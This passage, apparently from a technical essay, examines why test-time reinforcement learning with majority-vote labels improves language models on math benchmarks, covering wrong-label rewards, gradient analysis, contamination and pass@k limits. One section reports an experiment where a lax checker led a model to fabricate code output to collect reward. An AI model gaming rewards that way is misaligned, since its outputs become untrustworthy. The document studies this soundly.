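Zuo and colleagues give two main reasons why single answers can beat the original vote. The first is that the labels improve with the model. During the AMC run, the 16-sample vote became more accurate as the single answers did, and *Mirage or Method?* found the same on the tasks where TTRL worked. But this doesn't explain how the vote improves, since a wrong majority can become right only by luck or through what the model learns from other questions.

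The second reason is that a wrong label can still produce correct rewards. Suppose the correct answer is 3, the vote picks 5, and a response's answer is 7. That response gets a reward of 0, as it would with the correct label. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". At first, only 37% of the labels on AIME 2024 were right, but 92% of the rewards were. The starting model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer to a question made up only 16.6% of the responses on average.

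The 92% is less impressive than it looks. Giving every response a reward of 0 would have taught the model nothing, but those rewards would have been correct about 87% of the time, because the model got only 12.9% of its AIME responses right.

The wrong rewards all fall on the 63% of questions with a wrong label, where they make up about 13% of the rewards (8 divided by 63). On these questions, responses that match the wrong label are wrongly given a 1, and any correct responses are wrongly given a 0. Suppose four of 32 responses match a wrong label. GRPO gives those four an advantage of +2.65 and the other 28 an advantage of −0.38. A correct response among the 28 gets the same −0.38 as the wrong ones, so rejecting scattered wrong answers doesn't favour the correct one, and only a wrong answer is reinforced on that question. The update can still help if it improves the model's answers to other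 questions, which is the subject of the next section.

High reward accuracy is also temporary, because fewer responses are left to reject as the responses to a question converge on one answer. If every response agreed, reward accuracy would equal label accuracy. In the AIME run, reward accuracy dropped from 92% but stayed above 75%, while label accuracy rarely exceeded 50%.

Rahman and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels more directly. They trained models on 2,048 problems with gold rewards, but replaced some of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, which is the kind of mistake a vote makes. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% wrong labels in mathematics, while a Llama model got worse at 50%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's AIME run started with 63% of its labels wrong, within the range that Qwen models tolerated. But this tolerance only means that the remaining correct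 labels were enough to learn from.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) did the reverse, comparing ordinary majority-vote training with a version that masked every wrong label. The ordinary version improved and then deteriorated, while the masked version stayed stable. If wrong labels had helped on balance, removing them should have hurt. But the ordinary run ended in collapse, and wrong labels may do less damage in a short run on a small test set. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, for example, He, Zuo and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on only the 40 problems of AMC 2023, and its accuracy rose and held steady on both that set and AIME 2024.

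### A starting vote that may be too low

The trained model may also beat the starting vote because that vote understated what the starting model could do. The 1.5B model's results on MATH-500 suggest this. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest problems but 36.3% of the middle-level ones. It also wrote an average of 2,339 tokens on the easiest problems and 1,751 on the hardest. After training, it averaged 624 tokens on the easiest and 985 on the hardest.

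A likely explanation is that many responses ran until they hit the 3,072-token cap. Suppose that before training, as after it, a response that finished took about 624 tokens, and that all the others reached the cap. An average of 2,339 tokens then means that about 70% of the responses to the easiest problems were cut off. If all of those counted as wrong, more than 85% of the finished responses must have been correct. This rough estimate suggests that on easy problems the model mostly had to learn to end its responses.

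If cut-off responses count as abstentions, the vote can still pick the right answer from the finished ones. Cut-off responses do harm if the program takes a stray number in them as the answer, or if correct solutions tend to be longer than wrong ones. On Problem A from the first section, the correct answer has probability 0.40 and each of four wrong answers has 0.15. If the cap cuts off three-quarters of the correct responses and none of the wrong ones, the correct answer keeps only 0.10 and loses the vote. A model that learned to write the same solutions more briefly would then beat the vote without learning any mathematics.

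The AMC result may be a case of this. The trained 1.5B model scored 48.9% there, so a starting vote more than 20 points lower would be under 29%. That is hardly better than the 28.6% for one answer, assuming the two evaluations used comparable settings, and a vote over 16 samples usually improves on a single answer by more than that.

Starting scores also vary a lot between studies. Zuo and colleagues report 82.3% on MATH-500 for Qwen3-8B with thinking off. *Learning on the Job* (Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues, 2025) reports 69.6% despite a higher limit of 8,192 tokens, so the difference probably comes from the prompt or the answer extraction. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Qwen3-4B solved half of MATH-500 before TTRL but scored 0.0% on AIME 2024, which rose to 36.4% after TTRL. A model that could not solve any of the AIME problems would have had no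 correct answers to amplify, so the zero probably reflects the length limit or the answer format.

The runs on reasoning models are less open to this objection, because those models were already extensively trained and could write up to 32,768 tokens. On AIME 2024, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B rose from 66.7% to 75.0%, and Qwen3-8B with thinking on rose from 72.5% to 82.5%. These gains amount to two or three questions, and Zuo and colleagues don't compare the new scores with the majority vote of each model before TTRL.

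### Random rewards and contaminated tests

Most of the largest gains in TTRL come from Qwen models, which can improve on rewards that have nothing to do with correctness. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes a 2025 experiment in which Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

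It is surprising that random rewards do anything. They are as likely to push a given response up as down, so in a plain policy-gradient method the pushes cancel on average. *Checking the Checkers* lists three competing explanations:

- GRPO's clipping breaks the symmetry and amplifies a habit the model already has, that of reasoning in a style close to computer code.
- The model saw the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark free of such contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
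- The effect depends on how strong the model is. On this account the bias from clipping is too small to matter, and some models outside the Qwen family improve too.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that training with clipping on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy and teaches it nothing about which answers are right. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used coin-toss rewards to train an OLMo-2 model on strings of random tokens, with and without an instruction to solve a math problem. The results differed, so the prompt alone can elicit behaviour that random updates then reinforce.

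These results suggest that the votes probably don't account for all of the 36.7 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH-500. But random rewards can't explain all of TTRL's gains either. Llama-3.1-8B gained 15.1 points on MATH-500 with TTRL, although it could reconstruct few of the problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran TTRL on AIME 2025, which was held after the Qwen2.5 models were released. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 6.4% to 15.6%, a gain of about three questions, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct stayed at zero.

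Contamination also explains the size of the gains better than it explains why single answers beat the vote. If a memorized answer already wins the vote, it raises the starting maj@64 too. Contamination could widen the gap between the trained model's single-answer accuracy and that starting score only if the model had memorized answers that its samples rarely gave before training.

### What a fair starting vote would need

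A fair test would let the starting model finish nearly all its responses, use a prompt and voting temperature that suit it, and count responses without a readable answer as abstentions. The questions would be newer than the model, and the starting model should already answer in the expected format, which many base models don't.

The procedure in Wang and Heckel (2026), *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, could supply such a starting point. It first trains the model by reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer, to teach it the format, and then runs TTRL on the test questions. Before this training, several fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the original by an average of 27 points. After all the models went through both stages, the gap almost vanished, though models distilled from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead.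 Comparing a vote taken after the first stage with single answers after the second would show how much TTRL adds once the format is no longer a problem.

Wang and Heckel also ran their procedure on a random half of MATH-500, and the resulting models had nearly the same accuracy on both halves. If training had mainly made the majority answer to each question more reliable, accuracy should have been much higher on the half used for training. Most of the gain must therefore come from something that carries over to new questions, such as the format, shorter solutions or better reasoning. The labelled example in the first stage would also raise accuracy on both halves, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the votes.

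Comparing results question by question would be more informative than comparing averages. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* argues that most of TTRL's gain comes from problems the model could already solve, and that the model goes from right to wrong on more problems than it newly learns to solve.

### What the training costs

Zuo and colleagues trained for 80 "episodes" on AIME 2024, 30 on AMC and 10 on MATH-500. They don't define the term, but it almost certainly means one pass through the questions, since the smaller benchmarks get more episodes. Hübotter and colleagues use the word that way. Their runs cover 1,000 tasks in batches of eight, so two episodes take 250 steps.

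On that reading, the AIME run generates

$$30 \times 80 \times 64 = 153{,}600$$

responses, and GRPO trains on half of them. One 64-sample vote on each question takes 1,920, so training costs 80 times as much before counting the gradient steps. By the formula from the first section, a model whose single answers matched a 64-sample vote would need about 2,400 further questions to pay this back. The AIME has 30 new questions a year.

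For someone who only wants answers to these 30 questions, TTRL makes sense only if it beats the vote. Using the same 153,600 samples for voting would allow 5,120 per question, but a vote that large would mostly give the same answers as a vote over 64 samples.

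## Why wrong majority labels can still push the model the right way

A majority vote can't correct its own mistake on a question, so any correction has to come from training on other questions. GRPO adds up the contributions of all the prompts in a batch before it changes the shared weights, so the harm a wrong label does depends on the rest of the batch. Wilson and colleagues argue that correction could happen this way because the errors from many wrong labels mostly cancel out.

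The contribution of prompt $x_i$ is a sum over its $n$ responses,

$$g_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{ij}\,\nabla\log\pi(y_{ij}\mid x_i)$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the advantage of response $y_{ij}$. The batch update $G$ is the sum of these contributions. Majority-vote and gold rewards differ only on prompts with a wrong majority, so only those prompts make the vote's update differ from the gold update.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

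Wilson and colleagues split the vote's update into a part that lies along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp$$

The number $\beta$ is the *shrinkage*, the fraction of the gold update that is missing from the vote's update. The *misdirection* is the length of $E_\perp$ divided by the length of $G_{\text{gold}}$. Suppose the gold update would move the weights 10 units north, and the vote's update moves them 8 units north and 2 units east. Shrinkage and misdirection are both 0.2. A higher learning rate would make up for the missing 2 units north but also increase the movement east.

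Some reward errors shrink the expected update without changing its direction. Suppose a program flips each gold reward at random with probability $\varepsilon$. The average reward of a correct response falls from 1 to $1-\varepsilon$, and that of a wrong one rises from 0 to $\varepsilon$, so the gap between them narrows from 1 to $1-2\varepsilon$. The expected update shrinks by the same factor. With 30% of rewards flipped, it has 40% of its original length.

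### Why unrelated errors cancel

Four arrows of length 1 that all point north add up to an arrow of length 4. Four arrows at right angles to one another add up to an arrow of length $\sqrt4=2$. (This needs at least four dimensions, and a language model has billions of weights.) With 100 arrows, the totals are 100 and 10. In general, if $B$ vectors have typical length $s$ and an average alignment (roughly, an average cosine) of $\rho$ between pairs, their sum has length

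$$s\sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{1+(B-1)\rho}$$

This grows as $\sqrt B$ when $\rho=0$, but any positive $\rho$ makes it grow in proportion to $B$ once $B$ is well above $1/\rho$.

In a numerical example, each prompt's gold contribution has 1 unit in a direction that all prompts share and 7 units in a direction of its own. The average cosine between two prompts is 1/50, close to what Wilson and colleagues measured for Qwen3-4B-Base. Wrong labels make up 40% of the total, and each adds an error of 7 units. The last two columns compare errors in unrelated directions with errors that each have only 1 unit in a common direction, at right angles to the gold signal.

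| Prompts in batch | Wrong labels | Shared gold signal | Total of unrelated errors | Total of the common error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| 250 | 100 | 250 | 70 | 100 |
| 25,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 | 700 | 10,000 |

Unrelated errors are larger than the signal in a batch of 10, but only 28% of its size in a batch of 250 and about 3% in a batch of 25,000. The error the wrong labels share is a small part of each one's effect, but it is 40% of the signal at every batch size.

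Wilson and colleagues prove that misdirection from unrelated errors vanishes in large batches, no matter how many labels are wrong. But their result doesn't limit how much the gold signal shrinks. If nearly every label is wrong, the update may contain little misdirection but also little of the gold signal.

### Comparing the two updates

To measure this, Wilson and colleagues computed the gradient for every sampled response and compressed it to 65,536 numbers. They could then work out the update any reward would have produced from the same responses.

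Even two gold updates from different problems are far from parallel, because most of each update is specific to its prompt. The researchers therefore split the prompts into halves and measured the cosine between the vote's update on one half and the gold update on the other. They divided it by the geometric mean of the gold-gold and vote-vote cosines between halves, which removes the effect of sampling a limited number of prompts. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this gives $0.834/\sqrt{0.842\times0.831}\approx1.00$.

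| Before training | Gold against gold | Vote against gold | Noise-corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

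An estimated cosine can exceed 1, although a true cosine can't. On all five models, there is no detectable difference between the direction of the expected vote update and the gold direction. But a cosine stays close to 1 when the angle is small, so the intervals still allow a difference of up to 9 degrees for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 23 degrees for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

The vote's errors looked unrelated from one prompt to another. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine between the gold contributions of two prompts was 0.022 where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. For the vote's errors, it was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a random reward. The total error grew almost exactly as the square root of the batch size.

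These comparisons leave out prompts on which every response got the same gold reward, since those prompts produce no gold update. In the first Qwen3-4B-Base batch, that removed 92 of 256 prompts. The majority was right on 88 prompts in the whole batch, which implies that all 92 were like Problem C, with no correct responses. Such prompts affect only the vote's update. Including them left the corrected cosine at 0.985 but raised misdirection in the actual batch from 0.43 to 0.75, and the angle between the two updates from about 22 degrees to about 28.

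### How little a prompt's own label matters

On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a prompt's own gradient changed the model's output on that prompt less than twice as much as a step along another prompt's gradient did. In a batch of 64 or 128 prompts, most of the change in the output on any one prompt therefore comes from the other prompts' gradients. A prompt's own gradient accounted for 0.09–0.38% of that change on the two Qwen3 models and 0.83% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

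These percentages understate the influence. The underlying measure grows with the square of the change, so a share of 0.1% corresponds to about 3% of the distance moved. It also counts every change in the output, whether or not the change affects correctness. The share was much larger in small batches of eight prompts, at 3–10% on the Qwen3 models and 30% on the Llama model.

A more direct test used the 76 prompts in the first batch that had a wrong majority answer but at least one correct response. To a first approximation, the update from majority-vote labels made correct answers more likely for 82% of these prompts. Wilson and colleagues split the cosine between the batch update and each prompt's gold gradient into two parts. The other prompts in the batch contributed 0.075, almost the same as with gold labels (0.074), and the prompt's own wrong label contributed 0.007.

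This last number is positive, which is odd. If the responses to a prompt had nothing in common, rewarding a wrong answer would always work against the prompt's gold gradient, as it did on Problem B in the first section. So the responses with the majority answer must resemble the correct ones in some way. Perhaps both tend to reach a readable final answer, while many of the other responses don't.

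### What the shared direction may contain

About a third of the base model's training responses had no readable answer, and the vote and gold rewards both score such responses 0. After eight steps of gold training, that share fell to 16%. So vote and gold updates probably point in a similar direction partly because both teach the model to finish in the right format. The study had no comparison reward for format alone, which would have shown how large this effect is.

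A related hint comes from Rahman and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with gold rewards on only eight problems. The model gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 before its training reward levelled off. At the same step, a run with 2,048 problems did no better on similar benchmarks. Eight problems can't cover much mathematics, so the model must mostly have learned habits that help on many problems.

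Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested training on only wrong labels. They started with supposedly wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, removed the 16.4% of problems whose labels were actually right, and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems with the wrong answers as labels. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct labels, and no higher than one rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. As the share of wrong labels rose from 10% to 100%, the average drop in score grew steadily from 1.5 to 9.8 points.

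This is what we would expect from severe shrinkage. The model still learned the format from the wrong labels, but they didn't help it tell right answers from wrong ones. The runs also went through the same problems three times with fixed labels, so some errors may have built up. Either way, wrong labels make training less effective, even when the gradient keeps roughly the right direction.

### Random errors and errors with a rule

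Wilson and colleagues also corrupted the gold rewards for the same Qwen3-1.7B-Base responses in two ways. In one version, they flipped rewards at random. In the other, they flipped about as many using a rule that applied to every prompt, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right.

| Source of errors | Wrong rewards | Noise-corrected cosine with gold |
|---|---|---|
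| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Random flips | 30.8% | 1.036 |
| Flips by length | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| Flips by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Flips by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

When a fifth of the rewards were wrong, random errors left the update's direction intact, while the length rule turned it about 73 degrees away from gold. When nearly a third were wrong, the length rule turned it slightly more than 90 degrees away. But errors shared across prompts aren't always so damaging. A reward model trained on preferences also gave higher scores to certain kinds of response on every prompt, yet its update had a cosine of 0.982 with gold, presumably because its scores mostly agreed with correctness.

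These measurements cover single updates. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports the corresponding training experiments on arithmetic problems, using a small Qwen model and OLMo3-7B. Random errors mostly just slowed learning. When the checker also accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the model learned to write code and invent the code's output. When the extra accepted word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off early instead of collapsing, because the model could use that word and still do the arithmetic.

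Even random errors can do harm over a full run. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment that flipped the rewards on a random subset of questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of questions flipped, against 75.9% with none, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped. Training may fail even when the updates point the right way on average, if the remaining signal is weak compared with the noise.

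### Twenty steps with votes and with gold rewards

Wilson and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems at each step, one with majority-vote rewards (the break-even example in the first section) and one with gold rewards. After 20 steps of vote training, the vote update still delivered 98% of the gold update and pointed about 14 degrees away from it. Step 10 was an unexplained exception, where even gold updates from different problems were barely alike.

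The researchers tested the vote-trained model on the 134 level 5 problems in MATH-500, the hardest in the set, drawing 64 responses to each. The base model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After training, the majority was correct on 13 of those 66 and had become wrong on only 3 of the other 68. Majorities can also change by chance. When the researchers split the trained model's samples into two halves, 7.3% of the wrong majorities in one half were right in the other. At that rate, about five of the 66 would have become correct without any learning.

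Only one of these problems was in the training data, and two others closely matched training problems. So most of the 13 corrections must have come from what the model learned on other problems. Some could still be cases where the base model had a good solution but often failed to finish it.

| MATH-500 | Base model | Trained with votes | Trained with gold rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All problems, maj@64, step 20 | 0.747 | 0.772 | 0.845 |
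| All problems, gain in pass@1, step 20 | | +0.237 | +0.262 |
| Level 5, pass@1, step 10 | 0.185 | 0.320 | 0.344 |
| Level 5, maj@64, step 10 | 0.503 | 0.541 | 0.590 |
| Level 5, pass@1, step 20 | 0.185 | 0.374 | |
| Level 5, maj@64, step 20 | 0.503 | 0.585 | |

The step-10 figures average two runs for each reward. Over all 500 problems, the gold-trained model scored only 2.5 points higher than the vote-trained model on single answers, but 7.3 points higher on majority votes. Both rewards made the model more likely to give an answer it already favoured, but gold rewards more often changed which answer that was. The gap between the two rewards at step 10 was not much larger than the differences between runs with the same reward, so the size of gold's advantage is uncertain.

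Wilson and colleagues also doubled the batch for vote training to 512 prompts, which should have reduced any wrong push from unrelated errors. At step 10, the gap in maj@64 was still 3.7 points, but its interval includes zero.

### Single answers against the base model's vote

On the level-5 problems, the base model's vote was right on 68 of 134, or 50.7%. Both trained models' single answers were well below that, at 34.4% after 10 steps with gold rewards and 37.4% after 20 steps with votes.

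Wilson and colleagues report the gain in pass@1 on the whole benchmark but not its starting level, so we can only infer whether the trained models' single answers matched the base model's vote, which was right 74.7% of the time overall. To match it, the vote-trained model's single answers would have to be right about 88% of the time on the 366 easier problems. That model's own 64-sample vote was right only about 84% of the time on those problems, and its single answers are very unlikely to have been more accurate than its vote, so they very likely fell short. The gold-trained model's single answers were only 2.5 points better, so they probably fell short too.

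TTRL's single answers did beat the starting vote, but TTRL trained on its test questions many times. Here the test questions were almost entirely new to the model, and the 20 training steps covered only 5,120 of the 29,000 training problems, less than a fifth of one pass. Even on the training problems, the samples were still far from agreeing. At step 20 of the gold run, the majority answer averaged 51% of the readable responses. Level-5 accuracy was still rising between steps 10 and 20, so we can't tell from these runs whether single answers would stop at the base vote, pass it or collapse before reaching it.

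The vote run showed early signs of trouble. Its average majority-vote reward started 0.09 above the model's true accuracy, and the gap grew to 0.15, while the gap in the gold run stayed near 0.10. The vote-trained model's entropy also rose sharply after step 15, which Wilson and colleagues didn't investigate.

Errors can add up over steps even if they cancel within each batch. Between steps 3 and 11, the average cosine between the vote's errors at different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.40 for gold updates. When vectors of similar length are added, a cosine of 0.03 makes the correlated part of the sum outgrow the independent part after roughly $1/0.03\approx33$ steps, which is after these runs had ended. If both cosines stayed the same, the total error would settle at a roughly constant fraction of the total signal instead of shrinking towards zero. In practice, the gold signal also weakens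 as the model solves more of the problems. The collapses in earlier sections mostly came after hundreds of steps.

### The assumption that fails

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* proves that vote training converges to the starting model's most likely answer, assuming that the majority answer to a prompt never changes. That assumption holds if a prompt's own update determines how its answers change, as it did when the researchers trained on one problem at a time.

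When one prompt in a batch of 256 has a wrong majority answer, updates from the other 255 can make that answer less likely even though the prompt's own label rewards it. The 13 corrected majorities are examples of this effect on problems that had no labels of their own. Updates from other prompts can also make a wrong answer more likely, as in the collapse to a single answer for every question.

The proof describes training better when the model sees the same few prompts repeatedly. A prompt's own gradient then makes up a larger share of each update, and its wrong label pushes the model in much the same direction each time, so the pushes add up in proportion to the number of steps. This would explain why a model trained on 32 wrongly labelled problems became confidently wrong on them but improved on other benchmarks. The wrong answers it learned applied mainly to those problems, but it also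 learned general habits that applied everywhere.

### When errors share a direction

Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to fail where many prompts produce the same kind of mistake, as with widely held misconceptions. If a model has learned a false rule in physics, its majority answers to hundreds of questions may be wrong for the same reason, and each of those labels will strengthen the rule. A larger batch would only include more of them. Gold rewards should outperform votes most on such questions.

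Errors can also become shared across prompts during training. In a collapse like the ones described earlier, the wrong labels on many prompts come to reward the same answer, so the errors grow in proportion to the batch size, as the gold signal does.

Using diverse problems and not repeating them too often should help keep errors unrelated. Wilson and colleagues also recommend taking votes from the current model. At step 20, they relabelled the vote-trained model's responses with the base model's majority answers. The base model's answers were right on 33% of prompts and the current model's on 35%. But the base model's answers delivered only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for the current model's, and had slightly more misdirection. However, Shafayat and colleagues found fixed votes more stable over long runs.

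## How much verified training only makes frequent answers reliable

Even when a correct answer loses the vote, as on Problem B from the first section, gold rewards can make it the model's usual answer. It is hard to tell how often this happens in practice. Much of the gain from RLVR seems to come from problems like A, where the correct answer was already common and training only had to make it reliable.

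The DeepSeek team that introduced GRPO noticed a sign of this in 2024, when it sampled its 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model repeatedly on GSM8K and MATH before and after reinforcement learning. Training raised maj@k but not pass@k. The team concluded that training had promoted correct responses already among the model's samples, without making the model fundamentally more capable. It thought its setup might be partly responsible, because it had used simple sampling and only questions from an earlier fine-tuning stage.

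The flat pass@k suggests that few problems like C became solvable. Maj@k rose either because some correct answers with a narrow lead began to win small votes more reliably, or because some correct answers overtook a more common wrong one. Only the second would raise maj@k for large *k*, because making each problem's most common answer more common doesn't change which answer wins a large vote.

### Ahead with one sample, behind with 256

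Yue and colleagues tested this observation more broadly by comparing models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In mathematics, they drew between 128 and 1,024 samples per problem. Most of the mathematics models were Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and one was Llama-3.1-8B. The trained model was better with one sample, but the base model overtook it as the number of samples, *k*, grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at *k* = 128.

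They also followed one GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, using 2,000 competition problems for training and 821 similar ones for testing.

| Accuracy (%) | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| Step 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| Step 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| Step 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

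Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by two points. On new problems, pass@1 rose by only 3.2 points over the same steps, so most of the later improvement was specific to the training problems. Pass@256 on new problems fell by 4.4 points, or about 36 problems.

The first 150 steps added 15 points to pass@1 on new problems and lowered pass@256 by less than one point, so the narrowing in this run came mainly from continued training. On MATH-500, all six reinforcement learning algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried produced models with slightly higher pass@256 than the base model (96.4–97.4%, against 96.2%).

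Some of the early gain must also have come from better formatting. Yue and colleagues gave both models the same prompt without worked examples, and the base models often wrote unformatted or nonsensical responses.

The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems to rule out lucky guesses. The base model had written at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 GSM8K problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. They also checked that pass@k can detect when training expands the set of problems a model can solve. A model trained on responses from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every *k*.

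One study tested whether the trained model's reasoning was already available to the base model by measuring perplexity, which is lower when the base model assigns a response's tokens higher probability on average. On two competition problems, the base model assigned the trained model's responses about the same average probability per token as its own more typical responses. But this average can hide a crucial unlikely step. In a response of 1,000 tokens, one token with a probability of one in 10,000 raises perplexity by less than 1%.

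### Following individual problems

Yue and colleagues also listed the problems that the base model and the trained model each solved at least once. These lists show whether the two models solve the same problems, which pass@k averages can't show. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. In a batch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model didn't and missed four that the base model solved.

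Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, made a similar count with 1,024 to 16,384 samples per problem. For ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model given unusually long reinforcement learning training, they counted 2,388 correct solutions that both it and its base model found, 175 that only the base model found and 48 that only the trained model found. Every other trained model they tested also lost more solutions than it gained, though often by only a few.

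In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) studied why a model's single answers become correct after training. They trained five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and programming. They then took the test problems that each base model got wrong with greedy decoding and its trained version got right. They called the improvement on a problem *self-distillation* if the base model had solved it at least once in 16 samples, and *capability gain* if it hadn't.

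Self-distillation was the larger part at every model size. Each model learned to solve roughly a quarter of the problems it had originally failed, or about 800 problems for the smallest model and 380 for the largest.

The division depends heavily on the limit of 16 samples. If the base model solves a problem 5% of the time, it has a 44% chance of producing no correct answer in 16 tries, and at 2% the chance is 72%. So some of the capability gain must come from problems the base model could already solve, but rarely. Self-distillation combines problems like A with problems like B because it requires only one correct sample, not a winning vote.

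Nath and colleagues also tried to make more problems usable for training. When every response to a problem failed, their method, Guide, sampled again with a hint written by GPT-4o in the prompt, then trained the model to produce the successful responses without the hint, much as STaR did. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary GRPO raised average greedy accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.4% to 49.3%, and pass@16 from 58.1% to 67.1%. Training with hints raised them to 51.0% and 70.2%. Both kinds of training therefore broadened what the model could solve in 16 samples, but the greedy accuracy of both trained models was still below the base model's pass@16.

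### Which answers become reliable

The effect of RLVR on a question depends heavily on how often the base model already answered it correctly. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) drew 256 samples per question from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before and after RLVR and grouped the questions by the base model's success rate.

Reinforcement learning raised the average success rate by 36.6 points on training questions the base model solved 65 to 128 times out of 256, but by only 0.6 points on those it solved one to four times. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that groups of eight responses to the hardest questions usually contain no correct answer, so updates from easier questions determine how the success rate on the hardest ones changes.

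They also report that 16.7% of the test questions in the lowest of these groups dropped to zero successes. This is weak evidence of harm, because chance alone could account for most of these drops. A fresh set of 256 samples from the base model would contain no correct answer 37% of the time if its true success rate on a question is one in 256, and 2% of the time if the rate is four in 256.

In *Reachability Is Not Realization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) linked the base model's success rates to gains on individual questions. They compared two trained models with their base models on 300 questions from each of two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and DART-Math. They called a question *realized* if the model's default answer was correct, and *reachable* if at least one of 200 samples was correct.

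In the four comparisons, training produced between 11 and 68 newly correct default answers. All were for questions the base model had already answered correctly in its 200 samples. Training also turned between 6 and 24 correct default answers into wrong ones.

Training most often corrected questions that the base model already answered fairly well. Among questions whose default answer was wrong but whose samples were correct more than 35% of the time, training corrected 85–92%. A correct answer that common can lose a large vote only if a single wrong answer is even more common, so most of these questions were probably like A. Li and colleagues didn't report how the wrong answers were distributed, however.

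DAPO-32B, trained from Qwen2.5-32B on the DAPO problems, had the largest gain. Its default accuracy on DART-Math rose from 55.0% to 69.7%, while the share of reachable questions fell from 96.0% to 82.7%, a loss of 40 questions. Doubling the number of samples on half the questions didn't make the lost ones reachable again. The other model, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 12 points on the same questions and lost only two reachable ones, so accuracy can rise substantially without many questions becoming unreachable.

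The prompt also accounted for part of the improvement. When Li and colleagues gave the trained model the base model's prompt instead of its own, it kept only 41–50% of the newly correct answers they checked.

One result from Kim and colleagues is some evidence against the idea that RLVR only repeats what the base model could do. They fine-tuned the base model on up to eight of its own correct responses to each training question. Accuracy on test questions rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%, compared with 74.8% after RLVR. Fine-tuning the same base model on correct responses from the RLVR model gave 74.2%.

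The RLVR model's responses evidently contained something useful that the base model's typical correct responses lacked. Kim and colleagues conclude that such responses were absent from the base model's distribution. They may instead have been rare in it and become common as many small updates compounded. Either way, a base model can sometimes solve a problem even though its usual samples lack the reasoning that makes its answer reliable.

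### The base model's reach and its vote

People often summarize these results as showing that RLVR stays within the limit of the base model. That limit is pass@k, which is usually well above maj@k. Training that made the model reliable on Problem B would not extend what the base model could reach by sampling, but it would far outperform the base model's majority vote.

The distance between the two limits varies greatly. Li and colleagues drew eight samples from several untrained models on 150 GSM8K questions. Llama-3.1-8B's vote was right on 18.7% of them, but at least one sample was right on 44.7%. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 32.7% and 35.3%. A perfect checker therefore had 26 points of room above the vote in one case and less than three in the other. (All of these scores are low for GSM8K, so formatting or length limits probably spoiled many responses.)

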